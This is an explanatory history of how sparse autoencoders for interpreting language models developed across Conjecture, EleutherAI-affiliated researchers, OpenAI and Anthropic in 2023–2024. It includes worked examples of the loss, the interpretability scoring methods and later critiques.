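# How sparse autoencoders spread from Anthropic to OpenAI and academic labs, 2023–2024

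## What a sparse autoencoder does, and where the idea came from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. The autoencoder rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few components drawn from a large set. Researchers hope each component will stand for something a person can recognise, such as Korean text or "left" used as a verb rather than a direction. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. In October 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a detailed study of the method, and by June 2024 OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4. The idea predates Anthropic's study.

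### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward block whose hidden units researchers call neurons.

The obvious way to interpret such a model is to take one neuron, collect the passages on which it is most active, and look for what they have in common. This works fairly often in image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons that respond to curves, but says that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that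 responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Looking only at the strongest activations can also mislead, because many neurons look interpretable when most active but respond to other things when less active.

### What superposition claims

Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. If there are more directions than neurons, the directions cannot all line up with individual neurons, so a single neuron responds a little to several features.

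A network can represent more features than it has neurons because a space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features that aren't exactly perpendicular interfere with each other, so when one is active, others that overlap with it appear slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each occurs on few inputs, two overlapping features seldom occur together and interference stays low. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

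Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and Harvard, tested whether a network would really do this. Their toy network takes a vector x of n artificial features, squeezes it into m dimensions with a matrix W, and tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and the training loss is the squared error weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, when features are rarely zero, the network represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

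The ReLU is what makes this possible. Without it, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network the overlap always costs more than the extra feature gains. With the ReLU, a negative overlap costs nothing so long as only one feature is active, because the output it would have disturbed is cut off at zero.

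Elhage and colleagues use a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, to work out how many features a layer could hold this way. They find that for a fixed sparsity, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. But the proportion depends steeply on sparsity. If features occur on one input in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the bound rises by a factor of between six and seven.

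These results come from networks a few dozen units wide, on data built to be sparse. The paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Its evidence on this is indirect, namely that real networks, like the toy ones, contain both clean and polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still uses this account to explain polysemantic neurons, but adds that frequent features may need cleaner directions than rare ones.

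### Interpretation as dictionary learning

Suppose the hypothesis is right. Then there is little point in reading neurons one by one, and the task becomes to find the directions. Each activation vector x should be approximately a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of a few feature directions:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with most of the z's equal to zero

Nobody knows the directions d in advance, nor the weights z for any given input. Recovering both from a large sample of x's is called dictionary learning, or sparse coding, and the set of directions is the dictionary. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write any x as a weighted sum, even when the right dictionary is known. Requiring sparsity narrows the choice, because very few of those ways use only a handful of directions. Finding the sparsest one exactly is NP-hard, so every usable method approximates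 it.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE approximates the answer with two matrix multiplications. The encoder guesses the weights from the activation vector, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the weights:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + … + zₙ)

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The vector b is the offset, and b_enc sets how strong a signal must be to activate a latent. Training adjusts everything except λ. Bricken and colleagues used this architecture in 2023. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which describes OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE, uses it as its baseline.

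The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the input. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to total latent activity, which drives most latents to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. The penalty works only if the columns of W_dec have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every latent and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

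A two-dimensional case can be worked by hand. Take three latents whose directions point to the corners of a triangle, the arrangement that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses to fit three colours into a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the rows of W_enc are the same three vectors, b = (1, 1), every entry of b_enc is −0.2, and λ = 0.4. A trained SAE would learn its encoder and decoder separately.

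For the input x = (3, 1), subtracting b leaves (2, 0). Its dot products with the three rows are 2, −1 and −1, and adding b_enc gives 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2. After the ReLU, z = (1.8, 0, 0), so one latent is active. The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2.8, 1), so the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. The loss is 0.04 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.76.

A latent of 2 would have reconstructed x perfectly, but with a loss of 0.80. The penalty therefore gives a slightly wrong reconstruction a lower loss than a perfect one. This bias is known as shrinkage, and several groups tried to remove it in 2024.

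For a harder input, suppose two features are present at once, with strengths 2 and 1, so that x = b + 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.5, 1.87). Subtracting b leaves (1.5, 0.87), and the same steps give 1.3, −0.2 and −1.7 before the ReLU, so z = (1.3, 0, 0). The encoder misses the second feature because the overlap between d₁ and d₂ cancels its signal. The reconstruction is (2.3, 1), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79, and the loss is 0.79 + 0.52 = 1.31. The true weights (2, 1, 0) would give a lower loss, 1.20, but this encoder cannot find them in one pass. In this sense an SAE is a weak form of dictionary learning, and this limitation is also why the sparsity of real features matters so much to the method.

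Each input activated one latent, so L0, the average number of active latents per token, is 1 over this small sample. Researchers usually judge an SAE by L0 and reconstruction error together, because either is easy to improve by making the other worse. Gao and colleagues drop the L1 penalty and fix the number of active latents by keeping the k largest and setting the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey had published this rule in 2013.

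### Where the activations come from

The vector x can come from several places in the subject model, the language model under study. Bricken and colleagues took it from the neurons of an MLP layer, while Gao and colleagues took it from the residual stream. The choice affects what an SAE should be compared with. In an MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some incentive to line up with neurons, so a natural test is whether latents are more interpretable than neurons. The residual stream has no such favoured axes. Rotating it and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would change its coordinates but not the model's output. Superposition can occur in both places, since it requires only more features than dimensions.

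The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the length of x. In the worked example it is 1.5. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with expansion factors from 1 (512 latents) to 256 (131,072 latents). They did most of their analysis at a factor of 8. Researchers have to choose the factor because nobody knows how many features a real layer represents.

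### Sparse coding before 2022

Very little of this method was new. Gao and colleagues trace sparse coding with more components than dimensions to Mallat and Zhang's 1993 work in signal processing. The step that matters most for interpretability came from neuroscience three years later, when Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned the dictionary from data. According to the review *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, they described each photograph of a natural scene as a weighted sum of basis functions, required the weights to be sparse, and let the algorithm find the basis functions. The resulting functions were qualitatively similar to the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which are the patterns those cells respond to. The algorithm had been given no information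 about the visual cortex, so the result was an early sign that sparsity alone can recover meaningful structure. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then addressed codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, which superposition requires. The autoencoder half of the method developed separately, from Hinton and Salakhutdinov in 2006 through a series of sparse variants between 2007 and 2014.

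Researchers brought sparse coding to language by applying it to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language systems assigned to words. Faruqui and colleagues in 2015, Arora and colleagues in 2018 and Zhang and colleagues in 2019 decomposed these vectors into sparse sums. In one decomposition, "apple" was a mixture of components that the researchers labelled "dessert", "organism", "fruit" and "mobile and IT", plus a remainder.

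Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the idea to a transformer. They learned a single dictionary for the hidden states from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google with vectors of 768 numbers. Their objective was the squared error plus an L1 penalty on non-negative weights, which is the SAE loss apart from a constant. They had no encoder to compute the weights, so for each batch of vectors they ran an iterative solver, FISTA, for up to 1,000 steps, then updated the dictionary by one step. They repeated this 200,000 times, which took about two days on a single consumer graphics card.

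Many of the resulting directions were interpretable. One followed the word "left". In the lowest layer it mixed all senses of the word, but by layer 4 its top examples all used "left" as a form of the verb "leave". A simple classifier that used this one weight to decide whether "left" was a verb had an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained for that task. A higher-level direction responded to repeated passages, whatever their content. The test on "left" covers a single hand-picked word, so it shows that good directions exist but not how common they are. Still, by March 2021 the paper had shown that dictionary learning finds interpretable directions inside a transformer, a year and a half before *Toy Models of Superposition*. Gao and colleagues list it first among applications of sparse autoencoders to language models, although it does not use an autoencoder.

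Some researchers also worked on more than one of these stages. Olshausen co-wrote the 1996 paper and the BERT paper, and Yubei Chen worked on the 2019 study of word embeddings and the BERT paper.

### Three ways to recover features

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues added that superposition matters for safety. Someone who could list every feature in a model might be able to say what it will never do, but superposition is an obstacle to making that list. They proposed three strategies for overcoming it.

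- Build models without superposition, for instance by penalising activity during training, at some cost in performance.
- Leave the model alone and find the feature directions afterwards, which they described as a fairly standard sparse coding problem.
- Combine the two, by changing the model enough to make the later search easier.

They acknowledged that searching for features after training would be hard. For a large language model, it would mean factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into something perhaps a thousand times larger, with no way to know in advance how many features to look for.

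Within a year Anthropic had stopped trying to design models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues report that they trained models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and that the neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. Suppose four features occur equally often, never together, and each predicts a different next token, and suppose the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The result counts against the view that superposition is the only cause of polysemantic neurons, but it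 strengthened the case for decomposing a model after training.

Before publishing *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic sent an early draft to researchers elsewhere, and people at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of its experiments with their own code. Jeffrey Wu, one of the two people who did this at OpenAI, became an author of OpenAI's 2024 paper. So did Gabriel Goh, who had given detailed comments on the draft. The OpenAI paper cites Goh's own 2016 article on decoding "thought vectors" among earlier uses of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's ideas therefore reached OpenAI early, but at least one of the people who received them had already been working on related ideas for years.

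Bricken and colleagues themselves say that others had investigated sparse autoencoders independently, in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, before their own paper appeared. So the claim that the method came from Anthropic needs testing piece by piece: which ideas passed from one group to another, which ones two groups reached separately, how long each transfer took, and whether papers, code, shared drafts, conversation or job moves carried it. The cases are these:

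- **December 2022:** Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the company Conjecture, report on SAEs trained on toy data.
- **September 2023:** Hoagy Cunningham and an independent group publish SAE results on language models.
- **October 2023:** Anthropic publishes its study of a one-layer transformer.
- **From October 2023:** Other researchers replicate the work and release dictionaries and tools.
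- **January to May 2024:** Several groups repair shrinkage and dead latents, the latents that stop activating during training.
- **First half of 2024:** Samuel Marks and colleagues use SAEs to trace sparse feature circuits.
- **June 2024:** OpenAI publishes its top-k autoencoders, including the one on GPT-4.
- **After June 2024:** Other groups take up OpenAI's recipe.

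## Conjecture's report and the independent group that followed it, December 2022 to September 2023

In December 2022, three months after Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* described the problem, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the second of the paper's three strategies, which was to leave the model alone and search for the feature directions afterwards. They published Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* early, as an interim report, so that others could build on it. They took their method from the older literature on sparse coding, choosing the autoencoder because it was simple and scaled well.

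### Toy data with a known answer

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge got round this by making artificial activations out of features they had chosen themselves. Their recipe had five steps:

1. Draw 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. These are the true features.
2. For each data point, give every feature a probability of being active. Correlate the probabilities, so that some features tend to occur together, and make them decay along the list, so that some features are much more common than others.
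3. Rescale the probabilities so that 5 of the 512 features are active on average.
4. Decide at random which features are active, and give each active one a strength between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply each active direction by its strength and add up the results.

The autoencoder received only the sums as input. It had separate encoder and decoder weights, a bias in the encoder but none in the decoder, and decoder columns of length 1. Its loss was squared error plus an L1 penalty. This loss does not measure whether the autoencoder has found the true features, so it could in principle reconstruct the data well from quite different directions, and the three researchers thought this might happen.

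To find out, they compared the learned directions with the true ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For each true feature, they took the highest cosine similarity with any learned direction, then averaged these maxima over all true features to get the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS).

Suppose the true features point to the corners of a triangle, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and an SAE has learned directions at 10°, 120° and 180°. The closest learned direction to the first feature is 10° away, with a cosine of 0.98. The second feature has an exact match, with a cosine of 1. The closest direction to the third is 60° away, with a cosine of 0.5. The MMCS is (0.98 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83, even though the SAE has missed one of the three features. In 256 dimensions, the best match among 512 random directions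 has a cosine of about 0.2, so an SAE that had learned nothing would still score about 0.2.

On the toy data, the SAE recovered the true features almost completely when the L1 penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3, the report's "Goldilocks zone". With a weaker penalty, the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still get the features wrong, so low reconstruction error alone is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. With a much stronger penalty, no latents activated. The number of latents mattered less, since dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as true features recovered nearly all of the features. Researchers would therefore not have to guess the number exactly.

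### The first attempt on a language model

Without true features to compare against, the researchers needed other signs that an SAE had the right penalty and the right size. They used the toy data to look for some, and proposed three:

- **Dead latents.** On toy data these almost never appeared until the dictionary had more latents than there were true features, so their appearance could mean that it was large enough.
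- **Flat losses.** Over the range of penalties that worked, both parts of the loss stayed roughly constant.
- **Agreement between sizes.** Two dictionaries that have both found the true features should contain the same directions, while two that are wrong will probably be wrong in different ways. MMCS can measure this, with the larger dictionary standing in for the true features.

The third sign is the most useful, but it isn't conclusive. A dictionary that is too small could also show it if it learned the most common features individually, because a larger dictionary would contain those features too.

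They then trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer that they had trained on Wikipedia text. It had about 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The plots looked little like those for the toy data. In the layer they examined most closely, dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions, and even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents. Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents implied more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for every dimension of the residual stream. Conjecture called the evidence very weak and listed other explanations, including noise, too little training and the possibility that real models have no consistent features. But if the ratio held, extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them, and Conjecture wrote that building models without superposition looked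 increasingly attractive.

Sharkey later said he regretted giving any number in Conjecture's report, since many readers had taken it more seriously than he intended. He also strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. Other readers had criticized the toy data for having only twice as many features as dimensions. At that ratio, features interfere much less than they probably do in a real network, so the toy problem may have been too easy.

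One of the comments came from Anthropic, where a team had been "working on very similar things", also with autoencoders trained by gradient descent, but had not yet published any of that work. The comment suggests that the two groups reached the method separately and that Conjecture published it first.

On 30 April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge followed up with *Minor sparse coding update*, ten slides on work from January and February. They had made the toy data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions, and the language model much smaller. The model still had six layers, but its residual stream had 16 dimensions and its MLP layers 64 neurons. The plots for the toy data and the language model looked much more alike than before. The researchers very tentatively estimated that the third layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which roughly 600 were easy to label.

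The slides include a random sample of 31 labelled latents, which gives some idea of what "easy to label" meant. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters, and another to the 9 in dates of the form 19xx. But the researchers marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, and several others have labels that join unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". The sample, which came from a model too small to write coherent text, was better than the December results had suggested.

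### The public replications

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers could not simply rerun its experiments. The December report had promised code only with a final version. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, wrote their own code and released it on 2 June 2023 with a replication of the toy experiments. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné, who had worked on faster ways to start the training, supplied part of the code for generating data. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had each done a replication as well.

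Two weeks later the group published *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), which repeated the April work on a six-layer model with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128-neuron MLP layers. Training the model took about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. Robert Huben, later a co-author of the group's paper, contributed some of the analysis. The replication confirmed the main results and explained two puzzles in the original report.

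Dictionaries of different sizes had agreed poorly, so the group looked at the similarity scores of individual latents instead of their average. The scores formed two clusters. Some latents had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary, while others scored around 0.3, the score Huben's simulation gave for random directions. In a dictionary of 512 latents, most belonged to the first cluster. In one of 2,048, most had no counterpart, and many of those never activated, but more latents had a close counterpart than in the smaller dictionary. Larger dictionaries were finding a larger number of consistent directions, but they also contained more useless ones, which lowered the average and made the dictionaries appear to be failing.

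The other puzzle was a diagonal line across Conjecture's plots, which seemed to show that larger dictionaries need a larger penalty. The line was an artefact of Conjecture's code, which divided the L1 term by the number of latents, so the loss contained λ(z₁ + … + zₙ)/n. Doubling the dictionary size halved the effective penalty, and λ had to double to compensate. One reader had guessed this from the plots. Sharkey confirmed it at the time but defended the division as practical, and only later called it "pretty silly". Once the group removed the division, a single value of λ worked across a broad range of dictionary sizes.

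More training improved agreement between dictionaries, but so slowly that the group could not tell whether they would ever fully converge. The group had also thought the learned directions might be concentrated on a few neurons, as some accounts of superposition in MLP layers predict. Instead, by a standard measure of diversity, each direction drew on the equivalent of about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than a random direction would.

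Above all, the group had no systematic evidence that the directions were easier to interpret than neurons. Many of the strongest examples seemed to share a theme, but the same is true of many neurons. Comparing hundreds of directions with hundreds of neurons by hand would be slow and subjective, but OpenAI had just published a way to automate the comparison.

### How a language model scores an explanation

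In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (9 May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. First, a language model reads passages along with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A language model then reads new passages and, given only the explanation, predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Finally, a program compares the predictions with the real activations, which should match closely if the explanation is good.

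OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and code for generating and scoring explanations. GPT-4 wrote better explanations than smaller models did, but worse ones than people did. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reported that the method also worked less well when the model being explained was larger, perhaps because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

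Nothing in the procedure requires the unit to be a neuron. Cunningham's group applied it to latents as follows:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and record the latent's activation on every token. Rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and show five of them to GPT-4 with the activations marked. Ask it for an explanation.
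3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, and have it predict the activations on another five of the top fragments and on five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the score.
5. Skip any latent whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

GPT-3.5 made the predictions because scoring required the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, and OpenAI's public API did not provide them for GPT-4.

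Suppose a latent's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. If the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, it misses the weak activation at the end, but the correlation is still 0.97. If the explanation is too broad, the simulator might also predict a strong response on the second token, giving 0, 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the correlation falls to 0.53. The score therefore drops far more for a false peak than for a missed weak response, which barely lowers it. This makes the score less useful for testing whether a latent is monosemantic, since unrelated responses often appear at low activations.

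The sample was also small, at ten fragments (640 tokens) per latent. The group included top-activating fragments in the scoring because a random sample that small would rarely contain a strong activation. Including them made the test easier, so the group also computed a second score from random fragments only.

The SAE researchers took this part of their method from OpenAI. In its replication of 16 June, the group already described a plan to use OpenAI's code and asked for a few thousand dollars to pay for the queries, at roughly 20 cents each. It posted its first results on 17 July, ten weeks after OpenAI's publication. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program supplied the model credits, and members of OpenAI's interpretability team advised on the experiments.

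### Sparse autoencoders on Pythia

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues released the full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in September 2023. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two public models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They worked mainly on the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger.

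Their autoencoder differed from Conjecture's in one important way. It used the same matrix, M, for encoding and decoding:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M has length 1 and serves both to detect a feature and to write it back. Tying the weights like this halves the memory needed and leaves no ambiguity about which direction represents the feature. It hurt performance on MLP layers but not on the residual stream. The loss was again squared error plus an L1 penalty. A training run used between 5 million and 50 million activation vectors from the Pile, a large public text collection, and took less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card.

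Five people wrote the paper, and none listed a university department as an affiliation. Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Riggs listed EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that organises much of its work in public online channels. Cunningham also listed MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Ewart the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Huben listed no institution. Sharkey, who supervised the project, was by then at Apollo Research. EleutherAI supplied the Pythia models that the group studied, the forum where it worked and access to computing resources, which came from CoreWeave, a cloud company. The conference version, by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), has the same title and appeared at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

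#### Interpretability scores

The group compared its latents with four other sets of directions in the same activations:

- the coordinates of the residual stream itself
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible

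They scored 150 directions from each, using a dictionary with twice as many latents as dimensions. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored far higher than any alternative, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in layer 5, the last, the SAE offered almost no improvement. They suggest that later features may be more complex, or may be better explained by their effect on the output than by the input. The scoring cannot account for effects on the output.

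Being better than the alternatives did not mean scoring well in absolute terms. The paper lists the first five latents from layer 1, in the arbitrary order of the dictionary:

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
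| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The latents' average score is 0.31. The highest-scoring latent also has the explanation that sounds most polysemantic, so a high score does not guarantee that a latent has a single meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues checked several ways the comparison might have been unfair. Scores from random fragments alone were much lower for every method, but the SAE still scored highest, especially in early layers. A latent is also active on far fewer tokens than a PCA direction, which might make it easier to describe. To test this, the group built versions of PCA and ICA that allowed only a fixed number of directions to be active at once, matched to the SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap.

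In another check, dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well on interpretability as large ones, which complicates the link with superposition. An SAE that small cannot hold all the features that superposition implies, so the high scores show that sparsity finds interpretable directions but are little evidence of how many there are. The case for larger dictionaries is that they reconstruct more of the activations at a similar level of interpretability.

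#### A test on one behaviour

An interpretable direction might still play no part in the model's computation. To test for this, the group used indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" (the right answer is "Bob"). They ran the model on a target sentence with a different name, such as "Vanessa", then edited as few latents as possible to try to make it behave the same way on the original sentence.

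For each token, the edit was

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

where fⱼ is a latent's direction, cⱼ its activation on the original sentence and c̄ⱼ its activation on the target, and the sum runs over the chosen latents. If a latent has activation 1 on the original sentence and 3 on the target, the edit adds twice its direction. Everything else in the residual stream stays as it was, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. An existing search algorithm ranked the latents by their effect, averaged over 50 examples. The group measured success by KL divergence, which is zero when the edited model gives every possible next token the same probability as it does on the target sentence.

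In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the group needed fewer and smaller edits to get equally close to the target with SAE latents than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained with no L1 penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But the sparser dictionaries also lost more information and could not bring the model as close to the target, however many latents the group edited. PCA was the only outside method in this test, so the test doesn't show how ICA, the strongest rival on interpretability, would have done.

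#### Apostrophes and closing brackets

The case studies examined individual latents in more detail. Latent 556 responded almost entirely to apostrophes. When the group removed it from the residual stream, the model's prediction of "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives, weakened most. Other latents responded to apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The residual-stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes did so only at high values, and responded to other things at middle and low values.

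The group found this latent by taking a sentence containing an apostrophe and searching through the latents that responded most strongly to it. The first mainly tracked a coordinate with unusually large values, and the second responded to the apostrophe in names such as O'Brien. The case study is therefore good evidence that a clean latent exists, but not that a typical latent is this clean.

In a second study, the group traced causes across layers, starting from a latent in layer 5 that is active inside brackets and predicts a closing bracket. They took 20 passages on which this latent reached at least half its maximum activation, removed each latent in the previous layer in turn, and ranked those latents by how much the bracket latent's activation fell. They then repeated the procedure on the top-ranked latents to build a tree of causes running back through the model. In 2024, Samuel Marks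 and colleagues made circuits of this kind their main subject.

#### What the dictionaries missed

The reconstructions were far from complete. When the group replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so replacing the activations in just one of six layers made its predictions much worse.

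MLP layers were harder still. Many latents died, and in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. The remaining latents would then no longer outnumber the neurons, which removes the main reason for using an SAE. Separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents alive but did not solve the problem, and the group planned to try restarting the dead ones. Anthropic published its own study a month later, which focused on an MLP layer and credited this work.

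Conjecture had originally hoped to find the single right dictionary. In the appendix, Cunningham and colleagues reported that as they varied the penalty, sparsity and reconstruction error traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to indicate a natural choice of penalty. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists, but said they would need many more experiments to confirm it.

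### The same scores from random transformers

All four of the group's comparisons used other directions in the same trained model. None asked how an SAE would score on a model that had learned nothing. In January 2025 a team at the University of Bristol tried this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

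- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- the model as it stood before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

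They scored explanations by fuzzing, a method derived from OpenAI's that takes less compute. A language model receives an explanation of a latent and passages with certain tokens marked, then predicts whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. They scored 100 latents for each SAE.

The randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones, and the control's scores were much further away. This held across layers and model sizes. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the randomised and trained models. An interpretability score of this kind is therefore not enough by itself to show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

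Heap and colleagues suggest that text is itself sparse, and that a network preserves or even increases this sparsity, whatever its weights. To test this, they generated toy data with Conjecture's recipe, using the same 512 features in 256 dimensions, and confirmed that an SAE can recover the features. They then passed the data through a small random network. SAEs could still reconstruct the output sparsely, but they did nearly as well when the network's input was random noise with no features in it. So the random network seemed to create some sparsity of its own. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers, and they do not conclude that the latents of trained models are meaningless.

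They also found a difference between the trained and randomised models that the scores did not reflect. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, because most latents activated on only one token or a few. A latent that activates on one token is easy to explain and score, so simple latents from a random model can score as well as more abstract ones from a trained model.

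This makes the 2023 scores harder to interpret. The SAE's lead over other methods was largest in the early layers of Pythia-70M, where latents that respond to single tokens are probably most common, and it had nearly vanished by the last layer. However, the two papers used different scoring methods and different kinds of SAE, and the SAE still outscored PCA and ICA on a trained model, even if SAEs can also score well on a random one. The objection also applies less to the editing experiment, which measured whether changing a few latents changes the model's answer from one name to another, because a transformer with random weights cannot do that task.

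## Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, October 2023

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, within weeks of the paper by Cunningham's group. Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller model, but they trained their SAEs on far more data and tested the latents in more ways. They also explained how Anthropic had come to use autoencoders, which were at first one of several options.

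### How Anthropic came to autoencoders

After *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic tried all three of the strategies proposed there. Brian Chen ran the experiments on models with sparse activity, whose neurons were still polysemantic. Forcing the models to be sparse had replaced superposition with something harder to analyse, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives two more examples of the problem. One model had a rarely active neuron that responded to three unrelated kinds of text, and the right prediction depended on the neuron and the residual stream together. In another model, the researchers cut off the residual stream so that the output depended on the MLP alone. One neuron then fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy", and how strongly it fired determined what the model predicted next.

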